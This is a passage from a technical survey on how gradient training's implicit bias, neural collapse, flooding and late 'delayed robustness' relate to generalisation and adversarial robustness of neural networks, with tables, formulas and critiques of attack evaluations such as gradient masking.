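The theory gives a reason to expect good generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds imply that linear classifiers with large margins predict well on new data. The theory also seems to imply robustness, because a linear classifier's margin, divided by the length of its weight vector, is the ℓ2 distance an attacker has to move the closest training example to reach the decision boundary. The maximum-margin classifier makes this distance as large as any linear classifier can.

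### The margin of a deep network

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have this property if they have no bias terms after the first layer. The exponent $L$ is then the number of layers. Because larger weights alone increase the output, Lyu and Li study the normalised margin

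$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_n y_n f_\theta(x_n)}{\|\theta\|_2^{L}}.$$

They prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error, a smoothed version of this margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights is changing. The smoothed and exact margins become equal in the limit. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow.

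The direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the normalised-margin maximisation problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but it need not be the best solution, or even the best nearby. The guarantee is therefore weaker than for linear classifiers, where gradient descent finds the true maximum.

Lyu and Li tested how very long training affects a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST. The margin grew slowly with a constant learning rate, so they raised the rate as the loss fell.

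| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | $5.65\times10^{-5}$ | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | $1.30\times10^{-4}$ | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | $4.61\times10^{-4}$ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | $1.18\times10^{-3}$ | 99.1% |

The margin grew about twentyfold while standard accuracy fell slightly. Robust accuracy on the test images hardly changed for ℓ2 radii below about 0.2. At larger radii it rose steadily until epoch 935, but at some of them it gained little or nothing over the last 9,000 epochs.

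The experiments used a single gradient-based attack, and changing its settings did not change the overall result. The attack uses the differences between class scores rather than the cross-entropy, so the tiny losses should not stop it from working, but an attack without gradients would have been a useful check.

A larger margin does not necessarily make a network more robust. If the network's output, after dividing by $\|\theta\|_2^L$, changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of movement in the input, an attacker has to move a training example by at least $\bar\gamma/\beta$ to change its classification. A larger margin therefore guarantees a larger distance only if $\beta$ does not grow with it. In a linear classifier $\beta$ is always 1, but in a deep network it depends on how the layers combine, and can differ greatly between two networks with equally large weights.

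### A larger margin in a more fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the network with the larger normalised margin is much easier to attack. The training set has 10,000 examples with 10,000 coordinates each. Example $i$ is 100 in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The first 5,000 examples are positive and the rest negative.

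Both networks have one ReLU unit for each coordinate. They add the outputs of the first 5,000 units and subtract those of the other 5,000. In the thresholded network, unit $j$ outputs $\max(0,\,x_j/50-1)$, which is zero unless $x_j$ exceeds 50. In the network without thresholds, unit $j$ outputs $\max(0,\,x_j/100)$. On the training data, both networks output exactly $+1$ for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones.

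An attacker can take a positive example and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. In the network without thresholds, each of the corresponding units then outputs 0.0004. Together they subtract 2, which changes the network's output from $+1$ to $-1$. The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 2.8, compared with 100 for the example. It does not change the thresholded network's output, and an attacker needs a perturbation of length 50 to flip that output.

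But the thresholds count towards the size of the parameters. The squares of all parameters sum to 20,004 in the thresholded network and 10,001 in the fragile one. Both networks give the same outputs on the training data, so the fragile network has about twice the normalised margin.

Vardi and colleagues then prove that gradient flow leads to fragile networks in a whole class of problems. Their assumptions are:

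- The network has two layers of any width, with ReLU units, and trains on the logistic or exponential loss until it fits the data.
- There are $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and each class makes up at least a fixed share of them.
- The inputs are nearly perpendicular. If no inner product between two of them exceeds $p$ in size, $m$ can be at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$.

Under these conditions, every KKT point has a single vector, of length at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$, that flips the network's answer on every training example when subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. The vector points along the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label, so its direction is the same for every network that gradient flow might reach. A sufficiently wide two-layer network could fit the same data and resist perturbations of length proportional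 to $\sqrt d$. If $m$ is proportional to $d$ and the inputs are almost exactly perpendicular, a perturbation of constant length is enough to fool the trained network, while the robust one withstands perturbations whose length grows with $\sqrt d$.

In experiments, the effect persisted on data sets much larger than the theorem covers. The researchers trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. A single small perturbation then flipped the network's answers on at least 92% of the training examples. Networks with 100 units and with 8,000 units were about equally fragile.

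The theorem covers only attacks on training examples, and with random labels there is nothing to generalise. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations. Their data come from $k$ Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and the training set contains at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include some from every cluster. They prove three statements about two-layer ReLU networks:

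1. At every KKT point, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, even if it has far more parameters than training examples.
2. One perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$, up to a constant, flips the network's answer on nearly all new examples.
3. A network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations up to length $\sqrt d/8$.

Each unit in the robust network has a threshold, so only the unit for the input's own cluster is active, and an attacker has to overcome only that unit. The trained network is sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions, so small steps against each of them add up to a large effect, much as small changes to many weak features did in the data set of Tsipras and colleagues.

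The fragility here comes from the solution that standard training selects, and neither of the earlier explanations applies. The clusters are far apart, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. More data would not help, because the result holds for training sets of any size up to a limit that grows faster than any power of $d$. Larger networks would not help either, although Mądry and colleagues were probably right that small ones make robustness harder. With tight clusters, even copying the label of the nearest training example would be much more robust.

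It is uncertain how much this matters for real networks. The constants in the perturbation bound are unspecified, and the assumptions allow few clusters. With 10,000 dimensions and tight, exactly perpendicular clusters, $k$ can be at most about 26, so the perturbation is shorter than $\sqrt d$ by a factor of at most about 5, ignoring the unknown constant. The proofs also describe only the end of training. They are compatible with Lyu and Li's MNIST result because robustness can improve during training and still approach a limit far below what another network could achieve.

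### Changing the activation function

If the fragility comes from the combination of gradient descent and ReLU units, a different unit might remove it. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that it can when each class in the data consists of several subclasses, with $K$ subclasses in total. ReLU units tend to learn only the average direction of each class. The resulting network is accurate on unaltered inputs, but an attack of ℓ2 radius proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ defeats it.

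A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a class has $K$ subclasses whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. The average of the centres has length $1/\sqrt K$, and each centre's score, its inner product with the average, is $1/K$. An attacker who moves a centre directly against the average lowers its score by $1/\sqrt K$ per unit of distance, so a move of length $1/\sqrt K$ brings the score to zero. With 100 subclasses, that is a tenth of the centre's length.

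The paper replaces ReLU with a polynomial version of it. Units then tend to learn the directions of individual subclass centres, and the network withstands attacks up to a radius that stays constant as $K$ grows. The loss function and the data are unchanged, so the fragility was not an unavoidable result of gradient descent. In experiments on real data sets, shallow networks with the new activation were also much more robust than those with ReLU. This may not carry over to deep networks, where the layers interact.

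### When it is better not to fit the data exactly

Stopping training before the model fits the data exactly is another way to avoid a fragile solution. The usual argument for stopping early is that a model that fits the data exactly also fits noise in the labels. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that stopping early can improve robustness even when every label is correct.

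The first case is linear regression on Gaussian inputs, where the target is exactly $\theta^{*\top}x$ and $\theta^*$ has length 1. Because there are more dimensions $d$ than examples $n$, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest one. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the average squared error, so it does not fit the data perfectly. Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect.

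The attacker may add any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to $\varepsilon$ that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so the true target never changes. The error in the learned weights has two parts. Let $a$ be the squared error along $\theta^*$, and $b$ the squared length of the part perpendicular to it. The robust risk is then

$$a+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,b+\sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,b\,(a+b)}.$$

Without an attack, this is $a+b$. An attack makes $b$ contribute more, because the attacker can exploit only the perpendicular part. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights, which increases $a$ but reduces $b$. For very large data sets with $d=4n$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, their formulas give the following values.

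| Predictor | Error along $\theta^*$ ($a$) | Perpendicular error ($b$) | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge penalty, $\lambda=3.5$ | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under attack, the exact fit does worse than a predictor that ignores its input. A near-optimal penalty lowers the robust risk by about 6% and raises the standard risk by about 9%. The two risks therefore trade off, but this depends on the amount of data, since with $n>d$ the exact fit would recover $\theta^*$ and have no error of either kind.

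Donhauser and colleagues adversarially trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 8,000 coordinates each, against an ℓ∞ attacker with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The label was the sign of the first coordinate. Reducing the ridge penalty well past the point where robust training accuracy reached 100% substantially increased both standard and robust error on new data. Without any penalty, running gradient descent for longer had the same effect, so stopping early reduced both errors.

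At this radius, the training attacks can push about 8% of the examples across the true boundary, which might introduce hidden noise. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with perturbations that never changed the first coordinate, and the robust error still rose.

Their explanation, which they support with simulations but do not prove, is based on the margin. Since an ℓ∞ attack gains strength from every nonzero weight, a robust classifier should put its weight on few coordinates. The true classifier uses only the first. Its average margin is large, about 0.8, but among 1,000 examples the one closest to its boundary typically has a first coordinate of only about 0.001. Maximising the smallest margin requires moving the boundary away from such examples, which is possible only by putting weight on many irrelevant coordinates. A strong penalty favours a large average margin instead,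 which leaves more of the weight on the first coordinate. Even flipping some training labels reduced the robust error of the classifier trained without a penalty, because it made an exact fit impossible, but a well-chosen penalty always did better.

The proofs cover only linear models, but the researchers also trained small neural networks to distinguish ones from threes in a cleaned version of MNIST. Networks whose training was stopped early had higher robust accuracy than those trained to convergence. Lyu and Li found the opposite for standard training of a convolutional network on all ten digits, so even on MNIST, whether further training helps robustness depends on the network and how it is trained.

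## The neural collapse experiments: standard training past zero error

Margin theory predicts that a network keeps changing after it has classified every training example correctly, but not how much the change helps on new inputs. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) measured this for ordinary image classifiers. They trained 480 networks well past zero training error and found that the last layer approached the same simple geometric arrangement on every data set. They also report that standard accuracy and robustness improved during this extra training. The gain in standard accuracy is small but fairly consistent, while the evidence for the gain in robustness is weak.

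The data sets were MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes, with few labelled examples) and a version of ImageNet reduced to 600 images per class. The researchers trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on each. VGG is a plain stack of layers, ResNet adds shortcuts around layers, and DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later ones. They used cross-entropy loss and no data augmentation, and trained for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet. They tried 25 learning rates for each combination of network and data set (ten on ImageNet) and kept the run with the lowest test error at the last epoch.

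In these experiments, the terminal phase began at the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. The thresholds were below 100% because a few mislabelled images can prevent a perfect fit. Unlike the networks in the margin theorems, these networks were trained with a small penalty on large weights, which stops the weights from growing without limit.

### The four parts of neural collapse

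The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier. It works on features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Suppose there are three classes and each image has two features, so that every image is a point in a plane. When training error first reaches zero, each class is a loose cloud of points on the correct side of the boundaries. As training continues, four things happen:

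1. Each cloud shrinks towards its own mean.
2. The three means move to equal distances from their common centre, in directions 120 degrees apart, and so form an equilateral triangle.
3. The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. This is $-1/2$ for three classes and $-1/9$ for ten, where the angle is about 96 degrees. $C$ directions separated by equal angles cannot be further apart than this. Papyan and colleagues prove that if the first two parts hold exactly and the last layer is maximum-margin, the other two parts must also hold.

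The arrangement protects against noise in the features. If the three means have length 1, the corners of the triangle are $\sqrt3$ apart, so noise has to move a point at least 0.87 from its mean to cross a boundary. If two of the means were only 90 degrees apart, 0.71 would be enough. The neural collapse paper proves that, for Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero, no other arrangement of means with the same maximum length makes errors rarer.

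They therefore expected collapsed networks to resist attacks better. But the proof concerns noise in the features, whereas an attacker changes the pixels, and a small change in the pixels may change the features a lot.

### Standard accuracy after zero error

The table gives standard accuracy in per cent at the first epoch of the terminal phase and at the last epoch of training.

| Data set | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
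|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet (reduced) | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

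Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases. Across all 21, the median change was a gain of 0.35 points and the mean was a gain of 0.50. More than half the total gain came from the three STL-10 networks, and without them the mean was 0.24. Some gains were tiny. For example, the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 classified five more of the 10,000 test images correctly. On ImageNet, two of the three networks became less accurate, including the DenseNet, which lost 2.7 points.

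The experiment also favours the last epoch, because the learning rate was chosen by final test error. This selects runs that happened to end well, and nothing comparable was done for the earlier epoch. The first epoch with zero error is not necessarily the best place to stop. Someone deciding how long to train would want to compare the last epoch with the best earlier one, but the table does not give the accuracy of that earlier epoch.

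The learning rate fell tenfold twice in each run, after one third and two thirds of the epochs (one half and three quarters on ImageNet). Test error often drops sharply after such a cut, so where a cut came after training error reached zero, some of the gain may be due to the smaller steps rather than the extra training.

Finally, the lack of data augmentation kept accuracy below its usual level. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 finished at 89.4%, compared with the 93.0% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary ResNet-18. Augmentation alters the images at every epoch, so a network takes longer to fit them all, and the terminal phase may be shorter and have a different effect.

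### What the DeepFool figures mean

To measure robustness, Papyan and colleagues used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It treats the network as linear near the current input, moves to the closest boundary that this approximation predicts, and repeats until the prediction changes. For each combination of network and data set they attacked 100 test images and calculated

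$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{\|r(x_i)\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2},$$

where $r(x_i)$ is the perturbation that DeepFool found for image $x_i$. A value of 0.02 means that the average perturbation was 2% as long as the image. Between the first epoch with zero error and the last epoch, $\hat\rho$ rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the 21 cases. According to Papyan and colleagues, most of the improvement in robustness over a whole run happened in the terminal phase.

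This figure measures how stable a prediction is, whether or not the prediction is correct. It also has no fixed radius, so it is not a measure of robust accuracy. Like other attack-based figures, it is an upper estimate.

The researchers scaled the pixel values to have a variance of about 1, so a typical CIFAR-10 image has length $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, and the median gain of 2.52% would be roughly 1.4. If pixels run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is about 0.25, and the gain becomes about 0.35. That would be a substantial improvement against an ℓ2 attacker with the common radius of 0.5.

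This gain would help less against an ℓ∞ attacker. If the network is roughly linear near the image and its gradient is spread over the pixels like Gaussian noise, an ℓ2 distance of 0.35 corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of about 2/255. The usual attack radius is 8/255, so a fragile network that gained this much would still fail on most images.

The gain on CIFAR-10 was probably smaller, since the median also covers digits and clothing, which are usually harder to attack. The standard network of Tsipras and colleagues had only 1.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so nearly all its test images were within 2/255 of an error. That left little room for a gain of that size.

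The mean is about ten times the median, so a minority of the networks must account for most of it. The 21 gains add up to 5.15, and the 11 smallest contribute at most 0.28 of that. The ten largest must therefore average at least 0.49, a perturbation about half as long as the image. Fading an image halfway to the average image changes it by that much. Standard training is unlikely to have made so many networks that robust. More likely, DeepFool stopped finding nearby errors in some of them, as happens with gradient masking. Running a second attack that did not use gradients could have tested this.

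### Attacking collapsed networks with PGD

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested collapsed networks with a stronger attack. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for the training features to collapse, and then attacked them with ten steps of PGD. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the attack reduced the standard networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the arrangement of the features.

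The attacked images' features moved from the mean of the correct class to the direction of a wrong class's mean, with only a small difference in angle, rather than scattering between the classes. Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that pushed every image of one class towards the next class. All of these succeeded, and the features again ended up close to the direction of the target class's mean. The wide spacing of the means gave no protection, because a small change in the pixels was enough to move the features from one mean to another.

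This seems to happen in the later layers, where the perturbation had a much larger effect. Su and colleagues built simple classifiers that assign an image to the class with the nearest mean in a given layer. In the early layers of a standard network, where the perturbation had little effect, such a classifier still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly. That figure doesn't measure robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the full network. An attack aimed at the early-layer classifier would probably fool it more often.

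The experiments also included networks trained to be robust. PGD adversarial training produced collapse on both the original and the attacked training images, and the two sets of class means formed the same arrangement, though the attacked images clustered more loosely around them. With TRADES, both terms of the loss approached zero, but the variation within classes was roughly ten times larger than after PGD training, and the class means did not approach the symmetrical arrangement. Collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness, since TRADES produces robust networks without it, nor is it sufficient, since the standard networks collapsed but were not robust.

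This does not completely rule out the original claim, because robust accuracy could be 0% at the usual radius of 8/255 and still have risen at a much smaller radius during the terminal phase. Later experiments with much longer training did find gains under PGD. But over the few hundred epochs these networks took to collapse, any gain was too small to help at 8/255.

### Collapse on training images and on new ones

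Papyan and colleagues also suggest that collapse explains why networks that fit their training data exactly generalise well, but they measured collapse on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured the variation within each class separately for training and test images. They trained several VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on five data sets until the loss was close to zero. Variation on the training images usually became very small, although less so on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. Variation on the test images did not become negligible in any experiment.

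Full collapse on new images, with every image landing exactly on the mean of its most probable class, is unrealistic to expect. It would make the network as accurate as any classifier can be, even after training on ten images. Collapse on the training set guarantees nothing about new images, since a network can be constructed to collapse perfectly on its training images and give random answers elsewhere. Good generalisation does not require collapse either. Hui and colleagues point out that a network trained for less than one pass through a very large data set never fits it exactly, yet can be as accurate as one that fits its data.

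They also found that the two kinds of variation moved in opposite directions in some cases. As they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the features of test images became more tightly clustered and those of training images less so. The networks that collapsed most on their training data therefore generalised worst. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that training time may explain part of this, because features may take longer to collapse on a larger training set.

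Collapse can also discard information that would be useful for another task. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles, saved it at various points in training, and then retrained each saved network to recognise eight individual classes. The more collapsed the saved network was, the lower its accuracy on the eight-class task. They found the same on MNIST, where the first task was to separate odd from even digits. In the extreme case, where all vehicles have identical features, those features can't be used to distinguish a ship from a truck.

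The small gains in standard accuracy need a different explanation. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, propose one based on the margin $\gamma$ between two classes in the last layer. They prove an upper bound on test error with terms proportional to $1/\gamma$. Cross-entropy training keeps raising $\gamma$ after training error reaches zero, so those terms shrink.

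However, this margin is not divided by the size of the weights, so growth in $\gamma$ alone cannot explain better accuracy. The bound also contains a term for the complexity of the functions the network can represent, and this term increases when the functions can take larger values. The argument works only if the margin grows faster than the scale of the outputs.

Gao and colleagues also found that networks can collapse equally well and still differ considerably in test accuracy. The symmetrical arrangement can be rotated, and the classes can be assigned to its corners in different ways. For example, cats and dogs may be close together in the early features of one ten-class network and far apart in those of another, while their final means are the same distance apart in both. All these versions have the same training loss, so the degree of collapse cannot by itself predict how well a network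 generalises. In *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning with the information bottleneck*, Wang and Palmer (2023) argue that collapse does help under a different training objective, when the features keep information about the label and discard the rest.

### More updates, and a second fall in test error

Longer training can improve standard accuracy for reasons unrelated to collapse. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) studied networks trained on large batches, where a batch is the set of images used for one update of the weights. These networks tended to generalise worse than those trained on small batches. With 4,096 images per batch instead of 128, each epoch has 1/32 as many updates.

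Hoffer and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 and reached 92.8% accuracy with small batches and 86.1% with large ones. Adjusting the learning rate and the batch normalisation raised the large-batch accuracy to 90.5%. When they also trained for as many updates as in the small-batch run, it rose to 93.1%. Across the six combinations of network and data set they tested, which covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the additional updates raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.7 percentage points.

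Hoffer and colleagues also found that keeping the learning rate high after validation error stops improving can help, but the benefit appears only after the next cut in the rate, when the error drops further than it would have after an earlier cut. During the high-rate phase, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. The researchers suggest that the weights need this time to reach flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Training error was still falling in this phase, so the improvement does not depend on reaching zero error.

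Zero training error does matter in epoch-wise double descent, which Nakkiran and colleagues found in large networks trained on noisy labels. Test error falls, rises to a peak around when training error approaches zero, and then falls again. A comparison that starts at that peak can therefore show a large gain even if the network only recovers the accuracy it had earlier. This may be a problem for the comparison by Papyan and colleagues, although their data sets contain few wrong labels, so the effect should be weaker there.

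Test error does not always fall a second time either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that for medium-sized networks, which can only just fit the training data, test error falls and then rises without recovering, so it is better to stop training them early.

### Flooding

Flooding, a method from Ishida and colleagues, holds the training loss near a small constant $b$, and is the most direct test of whether that loss needs to approach zero. They trained for 500 epochs and chose $b$ on a validation set. They also recorded the accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, a comparison missing from the neural collapse experiments. The table gives some of their results. The Gaussian data consist of two overlapping classes in ten dimensions, with some labels deliberately flipped.

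| Data and network | Last epoch | Best validation epoch | Last epoch with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes, 1% of labels flipped | 90.5% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| Gaussian classes, 10% of labels flipped | 78.4% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 with augmentation and learning-rate cuts | 88.1% | 88.1% | 89.6% |
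| CIFAR-100, ResNet-44 with augmentation and learning-rate cuts | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

Continuing ordinary training past the best validation epoch was harmful mainly when there was label noise to fit. On the image data sets, which had no added label noise, stopping at that epoch was better than training to the last one in six of the 12 experiments and worse in the other six, with an average difference of almost zero. With 10% of the labels flipped, stopping early gained 2.7 points on the Gaussian data and between 2.1 and 5.4 points on two other artificial data sets.

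Flooding raised the final accuracy in nine of the 12 image experiments, mostly by less than one point, and lowered it slightly in two. In the remaining one, the $b$ selected on the validation set was 0, which is ordinary training. The chosen $b$ often still allowed zero training error.

A short calculation suggests why flooding might help. Suppose the loss $J$ hovers around $b$, so that a downhill step of size $\eta$ is followed by an uphill step of the same size. The second step does not exactly undo the first, because the gradient has changed in between:

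$$\theta-\eta\nabla J(\theta)+\eta\nabla J\big(\theta-\eta\nabla J(\theta)\big)\approx\theta-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Together, the two steps reduce the length of the gradient, which moves the weights towards a flatter region. Ishida and colleagues did find that the test loss around the weights was flatter at the end of training than when the loss first fell below $b$.

Flooding is consistent with the finding that extra training can help, since the weights keep changing for the full 500 epochs, but it makes near-zero loss an unlikely cause of the benefit. In the neural collapse experiments, the extra updates, the falling learning rate and the falling loss occurred together, so any of the three could have produced the small gains in standard accuracy.

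## Delayed robustness: networks that resist attacks long after they fit the data

Test accuracy sometimes rises long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) called this grokking. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on problems such as addition modulo a prime number. The networks soon answered all the training problems correctly but kept failing on new ones. Their accuracy on new problems rose only much later.

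An image classifier with ordinary settings doesn't usually show this delay, because its test accuracy rises along with its training accuracy. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tested whether a delayed improvement might still appear on adversarial examples. They report that robust accuracy rose late in many standard training runs, which they call delayed robustness. The effect is much larger than the DeepFool gains in the neural collapse experiments, and if it holds up, a network could become robust without adversarial training.

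### A late rise in robust accuracy

In their main experiment, Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training and no penalty on large weights, and attacked the test images with PGD throughout. Robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 weight updates, when the network already classified ordinary test images well. After 200,000 updates, it was almost equal to standard accuracy. Their tests included batches of 64 and 512 images, for which 200,000 updates would be about 260 and 2,000 epochs.

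They found a similar late rise in robustness in a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also found it in a small GPT-style language model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The attack on this model changed the vectors that represent characters inside it, because a character itself can't be changed by a small amount.

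Wider and deeper networks became robust earlier, as did networks trained with larger batches. More training data also made robustness rise earlier if the labels were correct, but later if they were random. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, often speeds up grokking on test data, but here a strong penalty delayed the rise in robustness.

### Linear regions and local complexity

The proposed explanation concerns where the network's function changes slope. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a linear function of its input on the other. A network built from such units is therefore linear within each of many small regions of input space, and its slope can change only where a unit switches on or off. For example, the one-input function $\max(0,x)-2\max(0,x-1)$ has three linear regions, with slope 0 below $x=0$, 1 between 0 and 1, and −1 above 1.

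Counting all the regions near an image is intractable, so Humayun and colleagues count the nearby boundaries instead:

1. Choose 25 random perpendicular directions and move a distance of 0.005 both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the image.
2. Feed the points into the first layer and count the units that are on for some of them and off for others. The boundary of each such unit cuts through the neighbourhood.
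3. Pass the 50 outputs to the next layer, count again, and add up the counts.

The total is the local complexity at that image. In the one-input example, the count for a neighbourhood of radius 0.005 is 1 around $x=0.998$ and 0 around $x=0.5$. The count is approximate in deeper layers because each layer distorts the shape formed by the points, but the distortion was small for radii up to about 0.014.

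Local complexity usually fell at the start of training, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. The second fall always came before the late rise in robust accuracy. Humayun and colleagues call this second fall region migration, because the region boundaries seemed to move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary. They checked this by computing the exact regions in flat slices through the input space of an MNIST network. Late in training, two slices near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two equally large slices further away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

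They conclude that a network becomes robust because it ends up nearly linear around each image, but a linear function can still be very easy to attack. A linear classifier has no region boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere. The classifier that averages the weak features in the data set of Tsipras and colleagues is linear, and a tiny perturbation defeats it. How far an attacker must move an image depends on the margin and the slope of the function, and local complexity measures neither. A fall in local complexity may accompany a rise in robustness, but it can't fully explain it.

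Humayun and colleagues also say that they lack a theory of why the boundaries first gather around the data and later move away.

### Why batch normalisation matters

All the image networks above lacked batch normalisation. When the researchers added it to the CIFAR-10 networks, the late rise in robustness disappeared or came much later.

Their explanation follows from the formula for a normalised unit. If $z$ is the input to a layer and $w$ the weight vector of one unit, the unit computes

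$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma\,\frac{w^\top z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $w^\top z$ over the batch, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. When $\beta$ is zero, the unit switches at $w^\top z=\mu$, so its boundary runs through the middle of the data. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and $w^\top z$ is 9, 10 and 11 for three images. A unit that switches at zero has its boundary at least 9 away from all of them. Batch normalisation moves the boundary to 10, exactly onto the second image. Training can move it away again by changing $\beta$, but the normalisation keeps tying it to the data.

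This limits how widely the result applies, since a ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation. It may also help explain why Su and colleagues found 0% robust accuracy in a standard ResNet-18 after 400 epochs. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, did not prevent the effect in later experiments. It rescales each input separately rather than using the batch mean, so it does not centre the boundaries on the data.

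### Testing for gradient masking

The reported effect is large enough to be suspicious. The smallest radius in the 2024 experiments was 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. At 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a gap of 18 points between its standard and robust accuracy, even after adversarial training of a huge network on generated images. If the 2024 result is right, a ResNet-18 nearly closed that gap with standard training, but a failing attack would produce the same curve.

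Long training with cross-entropy can cause such a failure, because the growing weights enlarge the network's scores, or logits, until the gradient is too small to represent. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its predicted probability, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x\ell=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

The first term lowers the score of the correct class $y$, and the second raises the others. If the correct logit is ahead of the nine others by 20, each wrong class has a probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$, and single-precision arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. The first term then vanishes, so the attack no longer lowers the correct score. If the lead is 110, the wrong probabilities are about $10^{-48}$, and the second term vanishes too. Dividing all the logits by 10 reduces this lead to 11 and raises the wrong probabilities to about $2\times10^{-5}$,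 which is enough for PGD to work again.

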